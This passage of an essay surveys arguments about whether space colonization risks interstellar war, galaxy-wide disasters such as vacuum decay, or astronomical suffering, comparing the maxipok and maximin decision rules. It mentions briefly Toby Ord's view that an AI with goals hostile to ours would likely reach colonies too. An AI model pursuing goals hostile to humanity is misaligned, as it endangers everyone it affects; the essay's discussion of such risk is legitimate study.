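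Torres argues more generally that defences have often lagged behind new weapons, and that with sufficiently destructive weapons even a short period of vulnerability could be fatal. Rendall answers that scholars disagree about whether a general balance between attack and defence exists, but that most who find the idea useful think the balance tends to favour defence. Their evidence comes from wars on Earth, in which attackers usually wanted to take something and hold it, so it is less relevant to attackers who only want to destroy.

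### Would they have a reason to fight?

In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher doubts that distant colonies would go to war, asking why he should care what his neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. He thinks Hobbes's trap requires scarce resources and a visible rival who could take them. Colonies that share no resources and seldom communicate would not meet these conditions, so he expects them to be less prone to war than people crowded together on Earth.

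Rendall makes a similar argument from history. Bolivia and Bhutan do not fight, presumably because they have so little to do with each other. Rendall also cites a theory that South American states have fought relatively few wars because barriers such as the Amazon make it hard for them to attack each other and give them less to fight about. Space might be an even more effective barrier in both ways.

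South America has not been entirely peaceful, though. Paraguay lost a large part of its population in its war against Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay in the 1860s. Rendall's other example, the long separation of Europe from the Americas, can also count against the argument, because natural barriers work only until someone has the means to cross them. The ocean prevented war only until Europeans had ships that could cross it, and their arrival was a disaster for the peoples of the Americas.

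There is also no historical example of two societies that hardly interacted but could each wipe out the other from a distance. Isolation would remove most of the motive for plunder, but it might not remove the fear behind the security dilemma. News about a neighbour's weapons might be twenty years old when it arrived, and it could be reassuring or alarming depending on what the neighbour had been building.

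Ćirković cannot rule out religious and political fanatics, but he expects wars of conversion to be rare because spreading a message by radio would take far fewer resources. He notes that religions today rely on televangelists rather than crusaders. This argument covers fanatics who want converts, but it doesn't apply to Torres's imagined cult that wants everyone dead.

### A disaster without a war

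Even colonies at peace could destroy each other. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that a single settlement might trigger, by accident or on purpose, a disaster that would spread through the whole galaxy. One possibility is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough event might tip a small region into a more stable one. That region would expand at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Nobody could see it coming, because no warning could travel faster than light.

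Stone also considers self-replicating machines that hunt down civilizations, and "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. He thinks the most likely motive for starting such a disaster would be to end suffering on an astronomical scale, which resembles the reasoning of Torres's extreme negative utilitarians.

Torres's central point is that the risk of catastrophe grows with the number of settlements. Suppose there are 100,000 independent settlements, each with a one in a million chance per century of triggering a disaster that kills everyone. The chance that at least one does so in a given century is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 10 per cent. The chance that civilization survives 100 such centuries is about 0.005 per cent, compared with 99.99 per cent if there were only one settlement.

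This reverses the insurance argument for colonization, because if a disaster spreads everywhere, every new planet is another place where it could begin. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Stone quotes, points out that 100 billion settled star systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. To keep their combined risk below 1 per cent per century, each system would need a risk below about one in ten trillion.

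Stone says that such a disaster, if it is possible at all, is nearly certain because the chances accumulate. That follows only if the risk per settlement stays the same or falls slowly. In the example above, if the risk halved every century, the chance of disaster over all future time would be only about 18 per cent. The argument therefore depends on whether civilizations would keep learning to control these dangers faster than new settlements and technologies created them.

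It also depends on unsettled physics. Ćirković calls the idea that our vacuum is unstable "pure speculation" and criticizes Torres for presenting it as the apparent state of the universe. Stone gave vacuum decay a 50 per cent chance of being possible. Even if the vacuum is unstable, people might never be able to concentrate enough energy to trigger its decay. The risk per settlement of one in a million was only an illustration, and the true risk could be zero.

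Distant galaxies are moving apart as the universe expands, and once they are far enough from each other, even a disaster that travels at the speed of light cannot cross the gap. Forethought suggests that its nightwatchmen could switch themselves off at that point. But this separation would take immensely long, and it would never protect colonies within the same galaxy from each other, because gravity holds their stars together.

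Monitoring could help sooner. A reader on the web forum LessWrong told Stone that superintelligent AI would probably govern civilization before anyone settled other stars, so nobody would be free to start a galactic disaster. Stone replied that the first interstellar mission might leave before then, although later, faster ships could probably catch up with it. He says the requirements for an adequate system "basically describe God". It would need complete knowledge of the routes to a galactic disaster, the ability to observe any activity that might lead to one and the power to stop it.

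Stone's *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026) is less gloomy. In 2025 he argued that attackers would eventually defeat any defence, but he now thinks fundamental physics favours defenders. He puts the chance that galaxy-wide risks are real and could destroy a galactic civilization at between 20 and 70 per cent, "depending on the day". He sets out three ways to reduce the danger: limiting each settlement's power, keeping settlements from diverging, or having fewer of them. People could, for example, cap the energy available to any one civilization, or send machines to gather resources from other stars without settling there.

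Stone regards moral convergence as one of the strongest reasons for optimism. If advanced civilizations tended to agree at least that nobody should risk destroying the universe, far fewer of them would try dangerous experiments. Torres expects settlers' values to grow further apart. Both arguments assume that the danger depends on how much values converge, although Stone's does not involve war.

Staying on Earth would remove the danger from our own colonies, but not the danger from alien ones. If Torres is wrong to assume that no other species can colonize the universe, Stone's reasoning applies to aliens too, and a disaster they caused could reach Earth. Ćirković adds that people confined to one planet would be an easy target for any aggressive species that had spread across the galaxy.

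Stone's argument supports Torres's fear of annihilation better than the fear of vast suffering, since vacuum decay would kill its victims before they knew anything was wrong. Suffering could be a greater problem if defenders have the advantage. As Forethought points out, a civilization safe from conquest could torment its own inhabitants on an astronomical scale, and its neighbours might be unable to stop it.

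## The moral argument: does a risk of war defeat the maxipok rule?

Even if the risk of war between colonies is real, staying on Earth also carries risks, including extinction, so people still need a rule for choosing between leaving and staying. Torres prefers maximin, which compares only the worst outcomes, to maxipok.

### Maxipok and maximin compared

An example with invented numbers shows where the two rules disagree. People can colonize space soon or stay on Earth for now. Staying leads to either an OK outcome or quiet extinction. Colonizing leads to either an OK outcome or an endless war, which is worse than extinction and bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

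| | OK outcome | Quiet extinction | Endless war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay for now | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| Colonize, if war is a toss-up | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Colonize, if war is likely | 20% | 0% | 80% |

(The words "for now" matter, because on Torres's reading of maxipok, people who stayed forever could never reach an OK outcome.)

If the chance of war is 50 per cent, maxipok favours colonizing, because the chance of an OK outcome is 50 per cent in space and 30 per cent on Earth. Maximin favours staying, because the worst outcome on Earth is extinction, which is less bad than a war in space. If the chance of war is 80 per cent, both rules favour staying.

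The strong claim, that war is likely, defeats the inference from maxipok to colonization but not maxipok itself. Bostrom built that inference into the abstract of *Astronomical Waste*, where he equated safety with the probability that colonization will eventually occur. The weak claim, that we cannot rule war out, is true whether the chance of war is 50 per cent or one in a million, so it cannot justify staying on Earth without a rule other than maxipok.

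Maximin is such a rule, but it ignores probabilities. If colonizing offered a 99.9 per cent chance of an OK outcome and a 0.1 per cent chance of endless war, people who followed maximin would still stay on Earth and accept a 70 per cent chance of extinction. Few of us would choose that way. The table also understates how bad staying could be, because it assumes that nothing worse than extinction could happen on Earth. Ćirković points out in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that people on web forums have discussed inflicting "eternal punishment" without any reference to space travel. Torres could reply that one planet has room for fewer victims. That is true unless the victims are simulated minds that take up very little space.

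### How bad would the war have to be?

A less extreme way to account for how bad war is is to assign an OK outcome a value of 1, extinction 0 and endless war −k, where k is how bad the war is compared with how good an OK outcome is. Staying is then worth 0.3 on average, and colonizing is worth 0.5 − 0.5k if war and an OK outcome are equally likely. Staying is better if k exceeds 0.4, meaning the war is more than two-fifths as bad as an OK outcome is good.

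More generally, if the chance of war is w, colonizing is worth 1 − w(1 + k), and staying is better when w is greater than 0.7/(1 + k).

| Badness of endless war (k) | Staying is better if the chance of war exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 6 | 10% |
| 69 | 1% |

Someone who thinks endless war is far worse than extinction therefore doesn't need maximin or the claim that war is likely. A 10 per cent chance of war may be enough, though they still need a reason to believe the chance is that high.

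They also need a reason to think k is large, and Torres's argument about weapons doesn't provide one. Colonies that can annihilate each other in a day are unlikely to fight for a billion years. A war that quickly killed everyone wouldn't be much worse than quiet extinction, so k would be close to zero. k would be large only if the suffering lasted, as it might for people living in permanent fear or for captives kept alive.

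Misery could last on such a scale even if some people who would rather be dead ended their lives. Animals and prisoners often cannot do that, and neither could simulated minds under someone else's control.

In his chapter on interstellar colonization, Gottlieb separates the question of how much weight suffering deserves from the question of how much suffering we should expect. He takes his method from David Althaus, who suggests imagining a utopia of x people that also contains 100 people in extreme suffering, and asking for the smallest x at which you would create this world. Someone who answers 10,000 requires 100 happy people for each one who suffers. The higher your answer, the higher your "n-rate", the rate at which you trade bad things against good ones. Your "e-ratio" is the amount of good you expect in the future for each unit of bad.

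If you expect ten units of happiness for each unit of suffering but think suffering matters a hundred times as much as happiness, you should expect the future to be worse than no future. You would then have more reason to prevent suffering than to prevent extinction. Gottlieb accepts that if you also thought colonization would make astronomical suffering more likely, you should oppose it even if it protected us from extinction.

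Negative utilitarians, who give priority to reducing suffering, have high n-rates. Some hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh certain kinds of suffering, which in effect makes k infinite. Any chance of such a war would then be unacceptable if staying on Earth carried none. Gottlieb finds a weaker version more plausible, in which suffering counts for more than happiness. He doubts that this version would settle the matter unless the e-ratio were very low.

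He expects the ratio to improve. Much suffering is a by-product of cheap ways to get something else, as in factory farming. Raising cows in a space colony would be so impractical that settlers would have good reason to perfect meat grown without animals. He admits that this argument covers only one kind of suffering, and it doesn't address war.

Gottlieb also discusses two of Deudney's other fears, that colonization will loosen restraints on dangerous technology and that it will create "monsters" nobody has foreseen. Gottlieb illustrates the monsters with a scenario from Marko Kovic, who writes about the risks of colonizing space. In it, ten billion people live on Earth about as well as people do today. Two billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems because an attempt to make the planet habitable failed, and half a million on Mars suffer from muscle and bone disease and radiation damage.

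Gottlieb thinks most moral theories would still favour this future over one with nobody on Mars or Venus, provided the settlers' lives were worth living. He hesitantly concludes that we should colonize space. Kovic himself wants people to start building institutions to govern colonization and make it as safe as possible.

### What delay could achieve

Torres, as quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions, concludes that every second of delay is desirable and that "the longer the delay, the better". Maximin alone doesn't support this. If war could follow no matter when people left Earth, the worst outcome of leaving in a thousand years would be about as bad as the worst outcome of leaving now.

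The conclusion does follow if colonization would do more harm than good on average. Each second of delay would then prevent some suffering, just as it loses lives in Bostrom's calculation. But the seconds themselves matter very little compared with a billion-year future, as in Bostrom's case for putting safety before speed. It matters more whether people can use the time to make war less likely.

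So people who follow maxipok might also favour a long delay. A thousand years is a millionth of that future, so, counting only the lost time, they should accept such a wait if it raised the chance of an OK outcome by more than one in a million. The bigger drawback of waiting is that a catastrophe might happen on Earth in the meantime. Gottlieb cites Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Colonies would reduce only part of that risk, though, since Ord thinks an AI with goals hostile to ours would probably reach them as well.

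### Compromise or precaution

Brian Tomasik worried before Torres did that colonization would multiply suffering. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), he puts the chance that human colonization would cause more suffering than it prevented at about 70 per cent. His estimate leaves out happiness.

War is a small part of his case. He also worries about settlers who spread wild animals to other planets, scientists who simulate creatures able to feel pain, and computer programs that suffer while doing useful work. He expects total suffering to rise even if our descendants try to rescue suffering animals on alien planets. Life on a planet's surface captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilization that used much more of it could run vastly more minds.

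Gottlieb would not find the 70 per cent figure decisive. He considers it trivially true that colonization would increase total suffering, because it would create more beings who can suffer. He reserves the term "astronomical suffering" for futures in which lives are much worse on the whole. Anyone who gives happiness no weight will disagree with him, and facts about space could not settle this moral disagreement.

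Although Tomasik is pessimistic, he doesn't want to fight colonization. He thinks somebody will go ahead anyway and that only extreme measures could stop them. He would let enthusiasts colonize space if they took stronger precautions against suffering, for example by agreeing not to spread wildlife. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign against colonization had a 1 per cent chance of preventing all the suffering, and that a bargain had a 30 per cent chance of preventing half of it. On average, the campaign would prevent 1 per cent of the suffering and the bargain 15 per cent. The bargain would also help if colonization turned out to reduce suffering overall, which Tomasik thinks is about 30 per cent likely.

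A 2026 book defends a position closer to Torres's. Peppiatt, in *The Case Against The Stars*, argues that one ought not to perform an action now if it meets four conditions:

1. The action is effectively irreversible.
2. It carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophic harm, meaning that we can be confident the probability is above zero even if we cannot estimate exactly how great the harm would be.
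3. Nobody can reliably prevent that harm under present conditions.
4. We can postpone the action without giving up comparable benefits.

According to Peppiatt, founding self-sufficient and autonomous colonies meets all four. So do seeding other planets with life and creating vast biological or digital populations.

This argument is more careful than the one from maximin. It doesn't apply to a research station that depends on Earth, and it would permit colonization once people could reliably prevent the harm. The fourth condition is the hardest to establish, because a colony's protection against extinction matters most if disaster strikes Earth while we wait. But a colony that will take a century to become self-sufficient offers no such protection at first, and starting to build it could be reversible.

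### How plausible must the danger be?

Peppiatt's second condition is very easy to meet. Danaher had already objected to this kind of reasoning when he discussed Torres in 2018. He complains that people who reason this way string together far-fetched but possible events that end in catastrophe, then treat the catastrophe as a reason for extreme caution. If mere possibility were enough, we would have to give up many everyday activities. He wants a standard for how plausible a danger must be before we have to act on it, and for how to weigh it against other dangers.

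He adds that people who reason this way are the ones most likely to strike first against a speculative threat. The arming game from the discussion of Hobbes supports his claim. A colony that refrains from arming may get 0, while one that arms always gets at least 2, so a colony that followed maximin would always arm, even if it were 99 per cent sure that its neighbour would not. Torres could recommend maximin only for the decision to leave Earth, but would then have to explain why it suits that decision and not the ones colonists would face later.

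The thresholds above partly meet the standard Danaher asks for, because they make the required probability depend on how bad the war would be. They don't remove his worry entirely, because if k were a trillion, a chance of war below one in a trillion would be enough reason to stay on Earth. Supporters of colonization have the same problem. With 10^38 lives per century at stake, almost any chance of securing them can seem to outweigh everything else.

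### Leaving the galaxy to others

Ćirković objects that if humans stay at home, another species may take the galaxy and spread its own values there. Those averse to suffering should fear this, he argues, because nothing guarantees that aliens would be less cruel than we are. If the aliens were kind, humans might live on in a sort of zoo, which would still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. In a footnote, Ćirković credits Seth Baum with the point that such a future might be very good for everyone else.

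In Nautilus, Torres avoids the problem by assuming that nobody else can colonize the universe, and mentions a recent study that suggests this. Ćirković thinks it strange to bet humanity's future on a question that astrobiologists have not settled.

Tomasik estimates how likely aliens would have to be for the objection to work. Suppose a wave of colonization causes 1 unit of suffering if aliens lead it and half a unit if humane people do. Colonizing first is then better if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 50 per cent. If there is also a 50 per cent chance that humane people lose control to forces no kinder than the aliens, the expected suffering from our own colonization rises to 0.75 units, and the chance of aliens would have to be above 75 per cent. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that aliens would come, and he is also unsure that humans would cause less suffering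 than aliens.

The objection is weaker still because the galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so another species is very unlikely to claim it during the thousand years we spend waiting. Ćirković has a good argument against giving up space forever, but a much weaker one against Peppiatt's postponement. He also says that he is not defending maxipok, and he calls the choice between it and maximin "something of a red herring", because people can value colonization for reasons unrelated to maximizing good outcomes.

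### Futures in between

Torres objects to maxipok because it treats extinction and endless war alike. In a January 2026 Forethought paper, MacAskill and Assadi criticize the rule for also treating all OK outcomes alike. Their argument doesn't depend on war. They think people alive today can make the future better or worse without causing or preventing an existential catastrophe.

In one thought experiment, terrorists have weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make civilization 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. If surviving without this government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without it and 0.95 with it. People who follow maxipok should still choose the government, because it removes the risk of extinction.

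The same calculation applies to a Leviathan in space. Suppose it reduced the future's value by 5 per cent. If war between colonies were no worse than extinction, the Leviathan would be worth having only if it lowered the risk of war by more than 5 percentage points. If war had a value of −k, the threshold would be 5/(1 + k) percentage points, or 1 percentage point when k is 4.

According to MacAskill and Assadi, maxipok would be justified if almost all possible futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless, and nothing we did could change that. They call this assumption Dichotomy. It might hold if any decent civilization eventually discovered what is good and pursued it. But they argue that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it.

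Dichotomy might also hold if there were a limit to how good a future could be and most surviving civilizations came close to it. But even if goodness has a limit, badness may not, in which case preventing extinction could sometimes make the expected future worse. Dichotomy could hold, too, if the best use of resources were so much better than any other that a civilization would either adopt it or achieve almost nothing. MacAskill and Assadi answer that different groups will probably divide the resources of space, so that some use them well and others badly.

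This last answer depends on groups being able to keep what they have, which is plausible if defence is easier than attack in space. Torres assumes roughly the opposite, so the two criticisms of maxipok apply to different futures.

They can still support the same policy. MacAskill and Assadi fear that people will make permanent decisions this century about world government, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space, perhaps with advanced AI to enforce them. Among other measures, they suggest a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring its resources, which would give people more time to think before dividing it up.

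Their approach also gives Torres a better argument than maximin does. Armed colonies that lived in fear but never fought might keep most of humanity's potential, so their future would count as OK under maxipok. In the earlier case, colonizing has a 50 per cent chance of an OK outcome and staying has a 30 per cent chance. If hasty colonizers could expect only an anxious peace, worth less than 60 per cent of the future they might have had by waiting, staying would be better, even if war is no worse than extinction.

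One reader of MacAskill and Assadi's case against maxipok objected that they attack a stronger claim than Bostrom made. Bostrom called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. To replace it, MacAskill and Assadi would have to show that people would do better by trying to improve the future in other ways than by following maxipok. The reader also suspected that most of the bad arrangements we could lock in would destroy more than 90 per cent of the future's value, and so would be existential catastrophes anyway. Another reader pointed out that rival governments might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

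This defence is reasonable for a rule meant to guide many decisions. It is less useful for deciding whether to colonize space, because people may be able to make that decision only once and the differences that maxipok ignores could be very large.

### Will the risk ever fall far enough?

Torres's argument also bears on a dispute about longtermism, the view that our decisions now should give great weight to how the far future goes. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the risk of extinction will ever fall low enough to support longtermists' claims about the value of preventing it. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity could expect to last about six more centuries. For humanity to expect to last a million centuries, the risk would have to be about one in a million per century.

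Longtermists often hope that settling space will lower the risk of extinction, but Thorstad thinks this unlikely, and the prospect of war between colonies gives him another reason for doubt. That prospect also creates a difficulty for Torres, because a civilization that will soon die out cannot suffer for a billion years. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall replies to Thorstad that many settlements, perhaps most, would remain vulnerable, but humanity would survive as long as some were safe. A single safe settlement would be enough to prevent extinction, though it would not help people caught in wars elsewhere.
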